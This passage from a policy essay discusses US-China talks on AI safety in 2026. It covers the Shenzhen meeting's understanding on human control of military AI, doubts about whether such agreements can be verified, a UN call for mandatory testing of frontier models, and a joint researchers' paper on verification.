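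The next round came in November, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterwards, Bessent reported an understanding that a human should be involved in any major military operation. Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Better capability tests would not help monitor it,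 because testing a model cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

Some of Trump's advisers doubt that any agreement with China could be verified. Shortly before the September summit, David Sacks, one of Trump's main AI advisers, contrasted AI with Cold War nuclear arms control, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) also quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media that wanted the United States to show first that safety rules work on its own companies. The voluntary White House Accord signed later that month seems unlikely to satisfy that demand.

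Sacks's claim is too broad. American evaluators already measure what published Chinese models can do, and large data centres are hard to hide. Sacks is close to right about secret models for now, because nobody has built a facility where two rivals could safely test one. But Sacks also treats verification as something that either works or doesn't. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs only enough detection to make cheating unattractive, and the amount needed depends on what a cheater could gain.

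That gain may be the larger problem. Daley expects a country to have little interest in mutual monitoring if it believes a lead in AI will bring a lasting and decisive advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. The two views are compatible, since the leading country gives up little by talking. Chan still thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

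Other governments want more. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they want mandatory testing with outside review, and ask the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such a body would need a way to update its tests, or its thresholds would soon mean little. But the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, which has one of the most experienced testing institutes. Even if the signatories agreed on an open-method clause among themselves, they could still have no right to use it on most of the models that worry them.

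Specialists from the two leading countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries could verify AI commitments. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

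The paper is not binding, but it sensibly starts with the question of how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check.
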